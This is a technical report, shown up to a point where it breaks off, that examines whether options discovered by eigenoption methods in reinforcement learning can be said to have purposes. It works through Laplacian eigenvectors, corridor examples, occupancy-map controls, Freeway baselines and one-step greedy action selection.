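# Judging whether a learned option has a purpose: what the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents can show

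## Options, the rewards that train them, and what "purpose" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Some agents also learn skills, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, that they can invoke as a single decision. Researchers call such a skill an option. Some algorithms build options without anyone specifying what each one is for, and people who watch the resulting behaviour tend to describe it as wanting or trying to do something.

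In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) ran an option-discovery algorithm on Atari 2600 games and reported options that "clearly demonstrate intent". In one game the agent seemed to head for a particular lane of a road, and in another for staircases, ropes and doors. What would make that description true? The agent may have been rewarded for reaching the staircase, or it may have been rewarded for something else and merely ended up there. Or perhaps "it wants the staircase" is just the most convenient way for a person to summarise the movement on the screen.

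The answer matters in practice. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, argues that skills with names like "reach the stairs" could let people follow an agent's decisions and correct them, which they could not hope to do from individual motor commands. The names only help if they describe the skills correctly.

### States, rewards and options

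At each time step the agent is in some state (in a grid world, the square it occupies) and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after R₁ gets about a third of the weight R₁ gets. With γ = 0, only R₁ counts.

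*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) set out the options framework that the field still uses. An option has three parts: a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door may start only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops once the door is open. A higher-level policy picks an option, and the option's own policy chooses every action until the option stops. The higher-level policy then picks again. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step.

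Klissarov and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require an option to optimise anything, so a policy that moves at random for twenty steps and then stops is a valid option. They reserve the phrase "purposeful options" for those that someone designed to achieve an associated objective. The objective usually comes from an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself and which is separate from the game's score.

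In 1999, Sutton and colleagues wrote eight options by hand for a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room had two options, each taking the agent by a short route to one of the room's exits. The researchers knew what each option was for because they had chosen its goal. In option discovery, people no longer choose each option's goal, because an algorithm constructs the options from the agent's experience. In the work relevant to this report, the algorithm does so without using the game's score.

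### Building a reward from a map of the environment

The method starts from a graph. Each state is a node, and an edge joins two states if the agent can move between them in one step. Write A for the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever an edge exists and a 0 elsewhere, and D for the diagonal matrix that records how many neighbours each state has. The graph Laplacian is

L = D − A.

If e assigns a number e(s) to each state s, multiplying e by L gives, at each state s, the number of neighbours of s times e(s), minus the sum of e over those neighbours. An eigenvector of L is an assignment for which multiplying by L scales every number by the same factor, the eigenvalue.

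A corridor of three squares is enough to see what comes out. Its Laplacian has the rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1), and its eigenvectors are:

- (1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 0. Every state gets the same number, so this one carries no information.
- (−1, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 1. The numbers climb steadily from one end of the corridor to the other.
- (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue 3. The numbers fall and then rise again.

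The eigenvalue measures roughness. It equals the sum of squared differences across all the edges, divided by the sum of the squared entries. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are therefore smooth: neighbouring states get similar numbers, and the large differences lie between states that are many steps apart. Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, had proposed these eigenvectors as building blocks for representing an environment. (The 2017 experiments use a normalised variant of L, which adjusts for states having different numbers of neighbours.)

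*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) plots the smoothest non-constant eigenvector for the four-room grid as a surface over the grid. The surface is highest in one outer corner and lowest in the diagonally opposite corner, and these are the two squares that are furthest apart.

The step from map to motive is short. Machado and colleagues in 2017 define an *eigenpurpose* as the intrinsic reward

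r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. The agent earns whatever height it gains on the surface and pays for whatever it loses. Where there are too many states to list, a vector of features φ(s) describes each state, and the reward becomes e · (φ(s′) − φ(s)), a weighted sum of the changes in the features. An *eigenoption* is an option whose policy maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. If e is an eigenvector then so is −e, so each eigenvector yields two eigenoptions, one that climbs the surface and one that descends it. In the three-square corridor, (−1, 0, 1) gives an option that goes right and (1, 0, −1) gives one that goes left.

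The option also needs a rule for stopping. The 2017 method gives the agent an extra action, *terminate*, with a value of zero. Let q(s, a) be the expected discounted intrinsic reward from taking action a in state s and then following the option's policy. The option stops in s when q(s, a) ≤ 0 for every ordinary action, that is, when the agent can't expect further gain. It can start in any other state.

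At least one stopping state always exists if the number of states is finite and γ is below 1. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to e(finish) − e(start), because the intermediate terms cancel. The total therefore depends only on where the route starts and finishes. If the agent starts in the state with the highest value of e, no running total can be above zero. The discounted sum is a weighted average of the running totals, so it can't be above zero either, and the agent stops.

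The highest state needn't be the only stopping place, though. Suppose the rough eigenvector is (1, −2, 1) and the agent starts at the left end of the corridor. Crossing to the right end gives a reward of −3 and then +3 one step later, for a discounted total of −3 + 3γ, which is negative for every γ below 1. So the agent stays on the left, and by symmetry an agent that starts on the right stays there. If the far peak is higher than the near one, the agent crosses the dip only if γ is large enough for the later gain to outweigh the immediate loss. Where the agent ends up under a given reward can therefore depend on the discount factor and the starting square.

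Current systems keep the reward but have mostly dropped the stopping rule. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, which has the best results on the hardest Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. One neural network estimates the smooth functions from the screen, and a second learns two options for each function, one to increase it and one to decrease it. Each option stops with a fixed probability at every step, wherever the agent is. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this now common choice to the difficulty of estimating q with a neural network accurately enough to trust its sign. An observer therefore sees such an option stop at a place determined partly by chance. The reward behind each option also changes as Wayfarer learns, because its estimates of the smooth functions change.

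### How the word "purpose" slid

The term "purposeful" is older than the 2017 paper. Machado and Bowling (2016), in *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*, considered environments that give an agent little or no reward, where it typically acts at random and stays near its starting point. They wanted an agent that commits to one course of behaviour for an extended period, and they called such behaviour "purposeful". The term therefore entered this line of work mainly as the opposite of aimless.

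Their algorithm records how the features change from one step to the next and extracts the main patterns of joint change with a standard matrix decomposition. For example, leaving a building changes light, temperature and ground surface together, and the method would merge these changes into a single pattern, "outside the building". Each pattern then becomes a reward. This early version uses "eigenpurpose" for the pattern itself, while the 2017 definition uses it for the reward. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a purpose as reaching the states where the option stops. They conclude that the agent shows "intentionality" because it reaches states further from where it started.

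Those are different claims, and the last is the weakest. The test environment was a ring of 4,096 positions with two actions, left and right, and no reward. With the basic actions alone, the agent's greatest distance from its starting point in a round of 1,000 steps averaged 29 positions over 30 runs. After five rounds of discovering options, it averaged 299. This is a real improvement in exploration, which the method was meant to achieve. But it is weak evidence of intention, because a program with the single instruction "go right" would travel 1,000 positions in the same time, and hardly anyone would say it had intentions.

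The ring also shows how much an observer's description can differ from the reward. The agent received its position as a 12-digit binary number, and the options it found were of the type "flip the i-th bit". Someone watching the agent move would say it was trying to get far away, but its reward depended on the digits.

### Three things that "purpose" can name

This report uses three separate terms. The *assigned reward* is the reward that an option was built or trained to maximise, which for an eigenoption is e(s′) − e(s). The *end point* is where the agent actually comes to rest when it follows the option. The *attributed goal* is whatever an observer names to explain the behaviour, as in "it wants the staircase".

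The standard view in reinforcement learning is that the assigned reward is the agent's purpose. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows when this is true. It defines a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and proves that a reward computed from the agent's latest experience can capture the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical conditions for rational preference under uncertainty, and the fifth limits how a preference between two histories can change when the same experience is added to the start of both. Some goals will fail these conditions, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field should relax some of its implicit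 assumptions, including the reward hypothesis.

Bowling and colleagues also separate the agent's own goals from goals that a designer has for the agent. Eigenoptions don't fit neatly into either category, because people chose the method that generates them but didn't choose the particular corner of the grid that the method selects.

An option's end point is a poor definition of its purpose because it doesn't determine the assigned reward, even though it is easy to observe. Machado and colleagues in 2023 compare eigenoptions with *covering options*, a related method that uses the same smooth eigenvector but gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching its highest state and 0 otherwise. In the four-room grid, the two methods produce options that end in the same corners. Eigenoptions are rewarded for every gain in height along the way and covering options only for arrival, but this difference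 can't be detected from where the agents stop. The corridor example shows the reverse problem, in which one reward has two end points.

An attributed goal can differ from both of the others. An agent crossing the four-room grid from corner to corner has to pass through doorways, and an observer who saw only the first half of the trip could reasonably conclude that it was heading for a door. Researchers had long expected useful options to lead to doorways, but Machado and colleagues found in 2017 that the first four eigenoptions in their ordering do not stop at a doorway's entrance, though the fifth does. Their own commentary contains a small error of this kind, even though they wrote the reward and the grid has only four rooms. They interpret the smoothest useful eigenvector as a "desire to reach the highest point of the plot" and place that point at the centre of a room, but the option they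 draw from it stops in the top right corner.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a well-chosen goal attributed to a system is ever more than a convenient way to predict it, a dispute associated above all with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". We can check a lot before taking a side.

### Why eigenoptions make a good test case

When an observer names a goal for an eigenoption, anyone can check it against the reward that produced the behaviour. They can compute e for every square of the grid, find the peaks, and see whether "it wants the corner" matches that reward. A goal named for an animal or another person can be compared only with more behaviour. Eigenoptions are therefore useful for calibrating observers. If people misread options whose rewards are known, their readings of systems with unknown rewards deserve less trust.

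The check compares an attributed goal with the assigned reward, but an agent may have learned that reward badly or, with a small γ, may discount later reward so heavily that it stops at the first minor peak. A match between the goal and the reward also wouldn't show that the agent represents the corner, or anything else, as a goal.

Even a known reward can be hard to interpret. In the Atari experiments, the features were the 1,024 bits of the console's memory, so each eigenpurpose is a list of 1,024 weights, one for each bit that might flip. The weights are not labelled with things in the game, such as a staircase. Machado and colleagues could tell what such an option was for only by running it and looking at where the agent went.

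## Maps and histograms of where an option takes the agent

Researchers usually find out what a discovered option does in a video game by running it and recording where the player's character goes. An occupancy map shows how often the character was at each position on the screen. A position histogram counts the time steps spent at each value of a single coordinate, such as height. The first claims that options in Atari games "want" something rested almost entirely on such plots. They are easy to read but can mislead, because several quite different processes can produce the same plot.

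### The first Atari experiments

Machado and colleagues used three Atari 2600 games in their 2017 study. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to fetch a key to open a door, and in Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The games ran on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and the features were the 1,024 bits of the console's memory.

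To gather experience, the researchers chose six starting states in each game. A fixed sequence of actions took the agent to a starting state, and from there it acted at random until the game ended. The agent repeated this in rounds of six until it had seen at least 25,000 new transitions. A transition is the list of changes in the 1,024 bits from one step to the next, and the program kept only one copy of each distinct list. The researchers then drew 25,000 transitions at random from everything the agent had observed, and each became a row of the final matrix.

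They then applied singular value decomposition, a standard method for extracting the main patterns in a matrix. There is good reason to expect this to work in a small environment where the features simply mark which state the agent is in. Each row of the matrix T then has −1 for the state the agent left and +1 for the state it entered. When every transition appears once, TᵀT equals 2L, where L is the graph Laplacian, so the patterns are exactly the Laplacian's eigenvectors. This is no longer guaranteed when the features are memory bits and the matrix contains only a sample of the transitions.

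The decomposition gave 1,024 patterns, and each became an eigenpurpose. The researchers examined all 1,024 resulting options for each game. In a grid world they would have started with the smoothest patterns, but they doubted that this order was meaningful in the games. The emulator was deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always had the same result. The agent acted on every frame and chose its actions by looking one step ahead.

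In Freeway, they reported that under some options the agent "clearly wants to reach a specific lane". Histograms of the chicken's height over an episode differed between options, while an agent acting at random failed to explore the road properly. Option #445 scored 28 points even though the game's score was not its reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the options they highlighted reached staircases, ropes and doors, much like the targets other researchers had specified by hand for that game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent spent most of its time at corners and intersections.

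### From memory bits to pixels

Console memory is a convenient input because particular bytes often hold the character's position. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) replaced it with the screen image in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*. In this follow-up, which appeared at a conference in 2018, they trained a neural network to predict the next screen, and the network learned its own features in the process. It also estimated the successor representation, the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect to encounter from now on. In a small environment, the eigenvectors of the successor representation match those of the normalised Laplacian after a rescaling, so they can be used in the same way.

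The researchers collected 500,000 samples per game from an agent that acted at random, and trained the network on them for ten passes. The agent then took another 50,000 random steps while the program stored the network's estimates in a matrix, and the researchers used the matrix's eigenvectors as the eigenpurposes. They tested the three earlier games and Bank Heist, another maze game.

Their main picture shows density plots for three of the games. Each option has its own colour, which is darker where the character spent more time. From these plots they concluded that the options "aim to reach a specific location and stay there". The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

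1. Visits pile up at one place, and the path leading to it is faint.
2. An agent that kept moving would have left a much more visible path. So the agent arrived at the place and stayed.
3. The agent always takes the action with the best immediate reward. If it stays put, no available action improves on staying, and the place is a local peak of the eigenpurpose.
4. The option therefore aims to reach that place.

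The first two steps are sound. The third works only if we know how the agent chooses its actions, which the researchers did, and if the agent had a real alternative. If a wall or a quirk of the game holds the character in place, every action leaves it where it is, so that place needn't be a peak of anything. The last step infers what the agent was aiming at from where it stopped, and a very small example shows how much we have to assume to do that.

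### A corridor of nine cells

Take a corridor of nine cells, numbered from left to right, with three actions: left, right and stay. An agent that walks into an end wall remains in its cell. The two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the corridor's Laplacian, up to scale and sign, are

e₁(s) = −cos(π(s − ½)/9)

e₂(s) = −cos(2π(s − ½)/9)

where s is the cell number. Their values are:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
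|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | −0.98 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| e₂ | −0.94 | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.17 | −0.50 | −0.94 |

Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 and follows an option that climbs e₁. Each move right gains height, so the agent reaches cell 9 after six moves. If the program records 100 positions, including the start, six are in cells 3 to 8 and the other 94 are in cell 9. The occupancy map has a faint trail and one dark cell, as in the Atari plots.

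A policy that always moves right, regardless of the agent's position, would produce the same record as the option, with six positions on the way and 94 in cell 9. No number of maps of this corridor could distinguish the two, because both end in cell 9 from every starting cell.

The option that climbs e₂, by contrast, moves right four times from cell 1 and left four times from cell 9, stopping in cell 5 both times. Each record has 96 of its 100 positions in that middle cell. No constant action can do this, because always moving left ends in cell 1, always moving right ends in cell 9, and always staying ends wherever the agent started. So two runs from opposite ends are enough to show that the option's action depends on where the agent is. A single run from cell 1 would not have been enough, because a fixed sequence of four moves right followed by staying put produces the same map.

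Varying the start is therefore an easy and powerful check, but only for end points away from the walls. If the end point is against a wall, the experimenter would have to change the corridor instead. Even the e₂ result is compatible with a fixed list of responses, one for each cell ("in cells 1 to 4, go right"), that contains no goal.

The e₁ option would differ from the always-right policy in where it stops. The 2017 grid-world experiments used the normalised Laplacian, whose eigenvectors have smaller values at cells with fewer neighbours. In the nine-cell corridor, this moves the peak of the smoothest eigenvector from cell 9 to cell 8, so the option would stop one cell short of the wall, while the always-right policy would continue to cell 9. In the follow-up, Machado and colleagues noticed that eigenoptions built the earlier way also ended one tile from the corners of the grid. A difference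 this small would be easy to miss on a density plot of an Atari screen, and most observers would name the corner as the goal in both cases.

### Other causes of a concentrated map

A constant action is one of several processes that can make an option without a goal look as if it has one. The table lists the main ones, with a control for each.

| Cause | How it produces a dark spot | Control |
|---|---|---|
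| Walls | Any policy with a slight drift collects at the wall it drifts towards | Run random agents that use each action as often as the option does |
| Traps | The character enters a place easily and leaves with difficulty | Start a random agent at the dark spot and time its escape |
| Constant actions and fixed sequences | The character moves until something stops it, or until the sequence ends | Run every constant action, and replay the option's recorded actions from a different start |
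| The game's own resets | The game keeps moving the character back to the same place | Log every reset and draw a separate map for each stretch between resets |

The first two effects can be large. If an agent in the nine-cell corridor moves right 60% of the time and left 40% of the time, wherever it is, it spends about 34% of its time in cell 9 in the long run, against 11% if it had no drift. If cell 5 is a trap with no exit, an agent that starts in cell 1 and picks among left, right and stay at random takes 30 steps on average to reach the trap, so about 70 of 100 recorded positions will be in cell 5. The same happens if the agent starts in cell 9, so an observer who only varied the start would wrongly conclude that the agent was heading for the middle.

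Resets matter especially in Freeway. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how a collision pushes the chicken back towards the start and a successful crossing returns it there at once. Both events add time at the bottom of the height histogram, whatever the option is doing. Traffic can also delay the chicken at particular heights, which could look like a preference for a lane.

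When the game and the policy are both deterministic, running an option again from the same start reproduces the same episode, so a histogram of thousands of time steps is a single observation. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives the example of the Brute, a program that exploits determinism by searching for a good sequence of actions and repeating it. An earlier evaluation had found the Brute ahead of the best learning method on 45 of 55 games, but it fails when small random disturbances enter the game. The paper proposes "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. An option that still returns to its lane under sticky actions must be correcting for the disturbances, which a memorised sequence can't do.

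The 2017 method can also produce a constant action in a less obvious way. If some bits of memory never changed in the 25,000 sampled transitions, the decomposition still returns patterns for them, and a pattern made up only of such bits gives a reward of zero for every sampled transition. An agent following that eigenpurpose would usually find all its actions tied. If the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, the option always takes that action. Running the constant actions and comparing their maps with the option's would expose these cases.

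These alternatives explain some of the displayed results more easily than others. The doors in Montezuma's Revenge are weak evidence, because a door that the explorer can't yet open works as a wall, so a constant action along the right platform would end there. Staircases and ropes are somewhat better, though a ladder restricts movement and may act as a partial trap. Corners in Ms. Pac-Man are similar to the e₁ case, since a character that keeps pressing against a wall stays where it is. Intersections are stronger evidence, because holding one direction carries the character straight through unless there is a wall on the far side. Stopping at one would therefore normally require the agent to change its action there.

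The lanes in Freeway are probably the best of these examples. According to *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the game has only three actions: do nothing, move up and move down. Doing nothing or moving down leaves the chicken at the bottom, and moving up takes it across the road repeatedly. Traffic aside, repeating any one of these actions shouldn't keep it in the middle. The histograms also differ between options even though the road is the same for all of them, so the layout of the game can't be the whole explanation. Machado and colleagues did include one control here, the random agent, which is evidence against a simple trap. They already had six starting states from the data collection, and histograms from all six would have made the case much stronger.

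Even then, a map of the character's position can reveal a goal only if the goal concerns that position. An eigenpurpose over 1,024 bits may put most of its weight on a timer or on the cars. Lintunen and Machado encountered this problem in Freeway with Wayfarer, their 2026 agent. The smoothest function their network learned tracked the two slowest cars, and it tracked the chicken's height only when they added a training objective that favours things the agent controls. If an option's reward depends on the cars, a histogram of the chicken's height is the wrong plot for finding its goal.

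### What holding "up" scores in Freeway

Option #445 scored 28 points, which looks impressive next to a random agent's score, and Machado and colleagues called it very close to that of state-of-the-art algorithms. Years earlier, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the software used in these experiments, had published scores that allow a more informative comparison. It reported results for several deliberately simple agents as well as learning agents. One of the simple agents repeats a single joystick action for the whole episode, and its published score is that of the best such action. Another repeats a single action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

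| Agent | Freeway score |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0 |
| Best of five learning agents, 2012 | 19.1 |
| Best constant action | 21.0 |
| Best constant action, with 5% random actions | 22.5 |
| Option #445 | 28 |
| Sarsa(λ), a learning agent, 2017 | 32.1 |
| DQN, a learning agent with a neural network, 2017 | 32.2 |

Bellemare and colleagues don't name the winning action, but it must move the chicken up, because Freeway gives a point only when the chicken reaches the top. Their agents chose an action every five frames, and the 2017 agent chose one every frame. That difference would spoil the comparison for most agents, but it shouldn't matter for a constant action, because holding the joystick up is the same behaviour however often the agent chooses it.

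So 21 of the 28 points, three quarters of the total, require nothing more than pressing "up" and ignoring the traffic. All five of the 2012 learning agents did worse than that. The two learning agents from 2017, whose scores come from *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, reached about 32 on the same kind of deterministic emulator. Measured from zero, option #445 achieves 87% of DQN's score. Measured from the constant action, it covers only about 62% of the distance to DQN. (Current agents score about 34, which leaves the picture much the same.)

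A constant action still can't account for the seven extra crossings, so the option must sometimes have paused or retreated at a helpful moment. It is less clear whether it did so because of the cars. Adding 5% of random actions to a constant action raises the score by 1.5 points, so variation unrelated to the traffic can improve the score somewhat. Option #445 was also one of 1,024, and the researchers presumably mentioned it because its score stood out.

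The option could still depend indirectly on the score. The researchers correctly point out that it never *explicitly* takes the game's reward into account, but Bellemare and colleagues note that the memory must hold the game's complete internal state, which would include the running score. An eigenpurpose can therefore put weight on bits that change when the chicken scores, although this one perhaps more likely put weight on bits that encode the chicken's height.

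The inference from the density plots doesn't apply to this option either. The chicken crosses the road 28 times, but the game sends it back to the bottom after every success, so it never reaches a place and stays there. The natural description, "it wants to cross", comes from knowing what the game is about.

### A handful shown out of 1,024

The 2017 study examined 1,024 options for each game and displayed a few. The follow-up showed "some of the meaningful options" from three games. Machado and colleagues judged the method ineffective in the fourth game, Freeway, and suggested that avoiding cars may require longer-term planning. They put the two meaningful options they had found for Freeway in an appendix. They showed only options that had an effect from the initial state of the game, which suggests that each map begins at the opening screen.

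In 2017 the researchers described the Atari results as "anecdotal evidence", and examples are enough to show that *some* options behave in a certain way. Selecting examples becomes a problem when chance could have produced them. Suppose that one aimless option in a hundred happened to produce a striking map. Among 1,024 aimless options, about ten would do so, enough to fill a figure. If the rate were one in a thousand, there would still be about a 64% chance of finding at least one, assuming the options behave independently.

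These rates are invented. Nobody knows the true ones, because nobody measured how often a comparable set of aimless policies produces such maps. A reader of the 2017 study can't tell whether five of the 1,024 options looked purposeful or five hundred. If only five did, the eigenpurposes mostly fail and the figure shows the exceptions.

If a researcher chooses which options to display because they look "meaningful", as if they have a goal, readers learn nothing about the other options from how the displayed ones look. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe this hazard for neural network research in general. They argue that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and that an image can act as a Rorschach test that reinforces what the researcher already believes. They want researchers to write down concrete null and alternative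 outcomes and to quantify the result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up their demand that claims about a network be falsifiable in principle.

Researchers working on Atari agents often inferred purpose from images without further tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers for their use of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on these maps, spread over 11 papers. Only 3 of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. An occupancy map is a more trustworthy record than a saliency map because it shows only where the character was, but concluding that the agent "aims" to do something requires much the same further inference from either map.

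A better study of the displayed options wouldn't have taken much work. Before looking at any maps, the researchers could have fixed a criterion. For example, an option passes if it spends at least 80% of the second half of an episode within one small region, reaches the same region from at least five of the six starting states, and the region is not one that the agent would end up in by repeating a single action. They could then have applied the criterion to all 1,024 options and to 1,024 control policies that follow randomly chosen weights on the same bits. If 200 eigenoptions passed, 190 passing controls would mean that the eigenvectors explained little of the result, whereas only 10 would make a strong case that they mattered. Readers would not have to rely on the researchers' choice of examples.

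Blind rating would also help test whether observers are just inventing the goals they name. Several people could look at a shuffled set of maps from eigenoptions and controls, without knowing which is which, and write down what each agent is trying to do. High agreement on the eigenoptions and low agreement on the controls would be evidence that the goals are not just invented. If people named goals just as confidently for the controls, their descriptions of the eigenoptions would deserve little weight.

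Research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s shows the risk of judging behaviour without a full count. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how researchers who had taught apes to sign relied on anecdotes, without proper baselines or control conditions. Herb Terrace then set out to document every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and the trainers, in a form that allowed statistical analysis. Terrace had been enthusiastic at first, but the results were negative and funding for the field collapsed. Eigenoptions may well do better under the same kind of analysis, and a complete record takes almost no effort to keep because every run is already on a computer.

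Repeating the discovery process also matters. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that "quite different option behaviors emerged" when option discovery was rerun with different random seeds. That method learns from demonstrations, and many sets of options fit the same demonstrations equally well. The finding may not carry over to eigenoptions, because the Laplacian of a fixed graph has definite eigenvectors. But the Atari experiments estimated the eigenvectors from 25,000 sampled transitions or from a trained network, and a second sample could give different options. If "the staircase option" appears in one run out of ten, it reflects that run more than the method.

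The same study gives a useful example of what a null outcome would look like. To find out whether its options were specialised, the researchers measured how much the agent used each one at different stages of a task. An all-purpose option should be used at every stage, so the usage graph would be roughly uniform, but it was far from uniform. This is a modest test, but unlike a gallery of selected maps, it could have produced evidence against the hypothesis.

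### Options aimed at random squares

The 2017 study contains one systematic comparison with a control, in the four-room grid rather than the Atari games. Machado and colleagues compared eigenoptions with "random options". They made each random option by picking a square at random and building a policy that goes there from anywhere in the grid and then stops.

Their first measure was *diffusion time*, the expected number of decisions an agent needs to get from one randomly chosen square to another if it picks among its actions and options at random. A low value means that the agent explores well. To compute it, they treated each square in turn as the destination and averaged the expected number of decisions needed to reach it from each of the other squares.

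Adding random options to the agent's repertoire one at a time, in 24 different sequences, usually increased the diffusion time by several orders of magnitude. The time fell only when the agent had an option for nearly every square. With only a few long-range options, the agent keeps returning to the same few squares, and choosing one option can undo dozens of single steps. The first few eigenoptions also hurt exploration, but a larger set greatly improved it. In a second test, agents with 64 options had to learn a route to a reward. No run with random options was competitive with eigenoptions, and in some the agent never learned to reach the goal.

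This is good evidence that the choice of targets matters and that eigenoptions do more than send the agent to arbitrary places, but it isn't evidence about whether eigenoptions have purposes. A random option has a purpose in the plainest sense, because its designer gave it one square to reach and it goes there from everywhere. An occupancy map would show a single dark spot from any start, and an observer who said "it wants that square" would be right. Random options would do at least as well as eigenoptions on every test in this section, yet they were nearly useless for exploration until the agent had a great many of them.

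The comparison is also limited to the grid, because Machado and colleagues saw no clear way to pick a random target state in a game whose states nobody can list. In the follow-up, they argue that eigenpurposes have a further advantage over random targets in Atari because eigenpurposes reward the agent at nearly every step, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead can reach a distant place and stay there.

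## What it shows when an option looks only one step ahead

In both Atari studies, the agent picked each action for its immediate intrinsic reward and ignored later rewards, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Machado and colleagues thought this made the results more impressive. It also supports a less impressive reading, in which the simulator and the reward function account for nearly all of the results and the agent for very little.

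### How the procedure works

The emulator that Bellemare and colleagues built can save the complete state of a game and restore it later, so a program can try an action and then take it back. One-step greedy execution does this at every step:

1. Save the game.
2. Play one action, read the new features φ(s′) and compute the eigenpurpose, e · (φ(s′) − φ(s)).
3. Restore the saved game and do the same for every other action.
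4. Play the action with the largest reward, then start again from the new state.

The term e · φ(s) is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The agent moves to whichever state it can reach in one step that has the highest value of e. In a grid world, it takes the steepest available step up the surface e(s). On a game console that shows 60 frames a second, the 2017 agent acted on every frame, so it looked only a sixtieth of a second ahead.

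Over a whole climb, the undiscounted rewards add up to e(end) − e(start). In the nine-cell corridor, an agent that climbs e₁ from cell 3 to cell 9 gains 0.30, 0.34, 0.34, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.12. The total, 1.62, is the difference in e₁ between the two cells. No planner could gain more, because e₁ is highest at cell 9. An agent that looks only one step ahead loses no reward when every uphill path leads to the highest point.

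The procedure also guarantees that the agent comes to rest, provided that it can stay where it is and that e depends only on its position. Every move it makes raises e, so it can never return to a cell it has left, and sooner or later it runs out of higher cells. This is true for *any* set of numbers. If we assign nine random numbers to the corridor, there will be 3.3 peaks on average, and the agent will usually climb a step or two and stop. A dark spot on the occupancy map is therefore poor evidence that e is special, let alone that the agent has a purpose. The distance it covers is more informative, since e₁ takes it all the way from cell 1 to cell 9. (In a game the guarantee is weaker, because timers and cars can change e while the character stands still.)

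### What "even with" is evidence for

Machado and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they obtained options showing clear intent "even with such a myopic action selection mechanism", which looked only one step ahead. In the follow-up, they explained that they had used this shortcut because their computing power was limited. They called it "not ideal" because the resulting options can't deal with delayed rewards, but they also took the agent's success as a sign that eigenpurposes are dense, informative rewards.

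The corridor shows that this is a good argument. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 and receives a reward of 1 for arriving in cell 9 and nothing otherwise. Until it reaches cell 8, where the reward is one step away, all its actions look equally good. If it breaks ties at random, it takes 75 steps on average to get to cell 8. With e₁ it reaches cell 9 in six steps.

The conclusion is about the reward, because no policy was trained for any option in the Atari experiments. The emulator showed exactly what each action would do next, and e set the direction.

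There is even an exact sense in which e already contains the missing foresight. The successor representation Ψ of a random agent counts its discounted future visits to each state, so if the agent collected a reward r(s′) in each state s′, its expected return from s would be the sum of Ψ(s, s′) r(s′). Now let the reward in each state be e itself. Because e is an eigenvector of Ψ, the expected return from s is simply a fixed multiple of e(s). For e₁ in the nine-cell corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9 in Ψ, the multiple is about 7.3. So the agent that moves to the highest neighbouring cell is choosing the cell from which a random walker would collect the most height in the long run. It looks one step ahead, but the numbers it compares summarise what happens over many steps. (With memory bits or a neural network's features, the correspondence is only approximate.)

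One-step choices of this kind often work. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) examined the rule of always taking the action that would have the highest expected return if the agent acted at random afterwards. The rule was optimal in about two-thirds of the 155 environments considered, and in 80 of the 95 where PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy. These figures concern the environments' own rewards and don't carry over to eigenpurposes, but they show that successful behaviour needn't involve planning at the moment of choice.

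When an option succeeds while looking only one step ahead, I would infer that its reward is well shaped, but I would not go on to infer intent. Taking foresight away from an agent leaves less in it that could count as a purpose, so it is misleading to say that the option succeeds "even with" a one-step horizon, as if a strong purpose had overcome a handicap.

### Two peaks in the corridor

So far the surfaces have had one peak. The next eigenvector of the corridor's Laplacian has two:

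e₃(s) = −cos(3π(s − ½)/9)

The table gives its values, together with those of the corresponding eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian.

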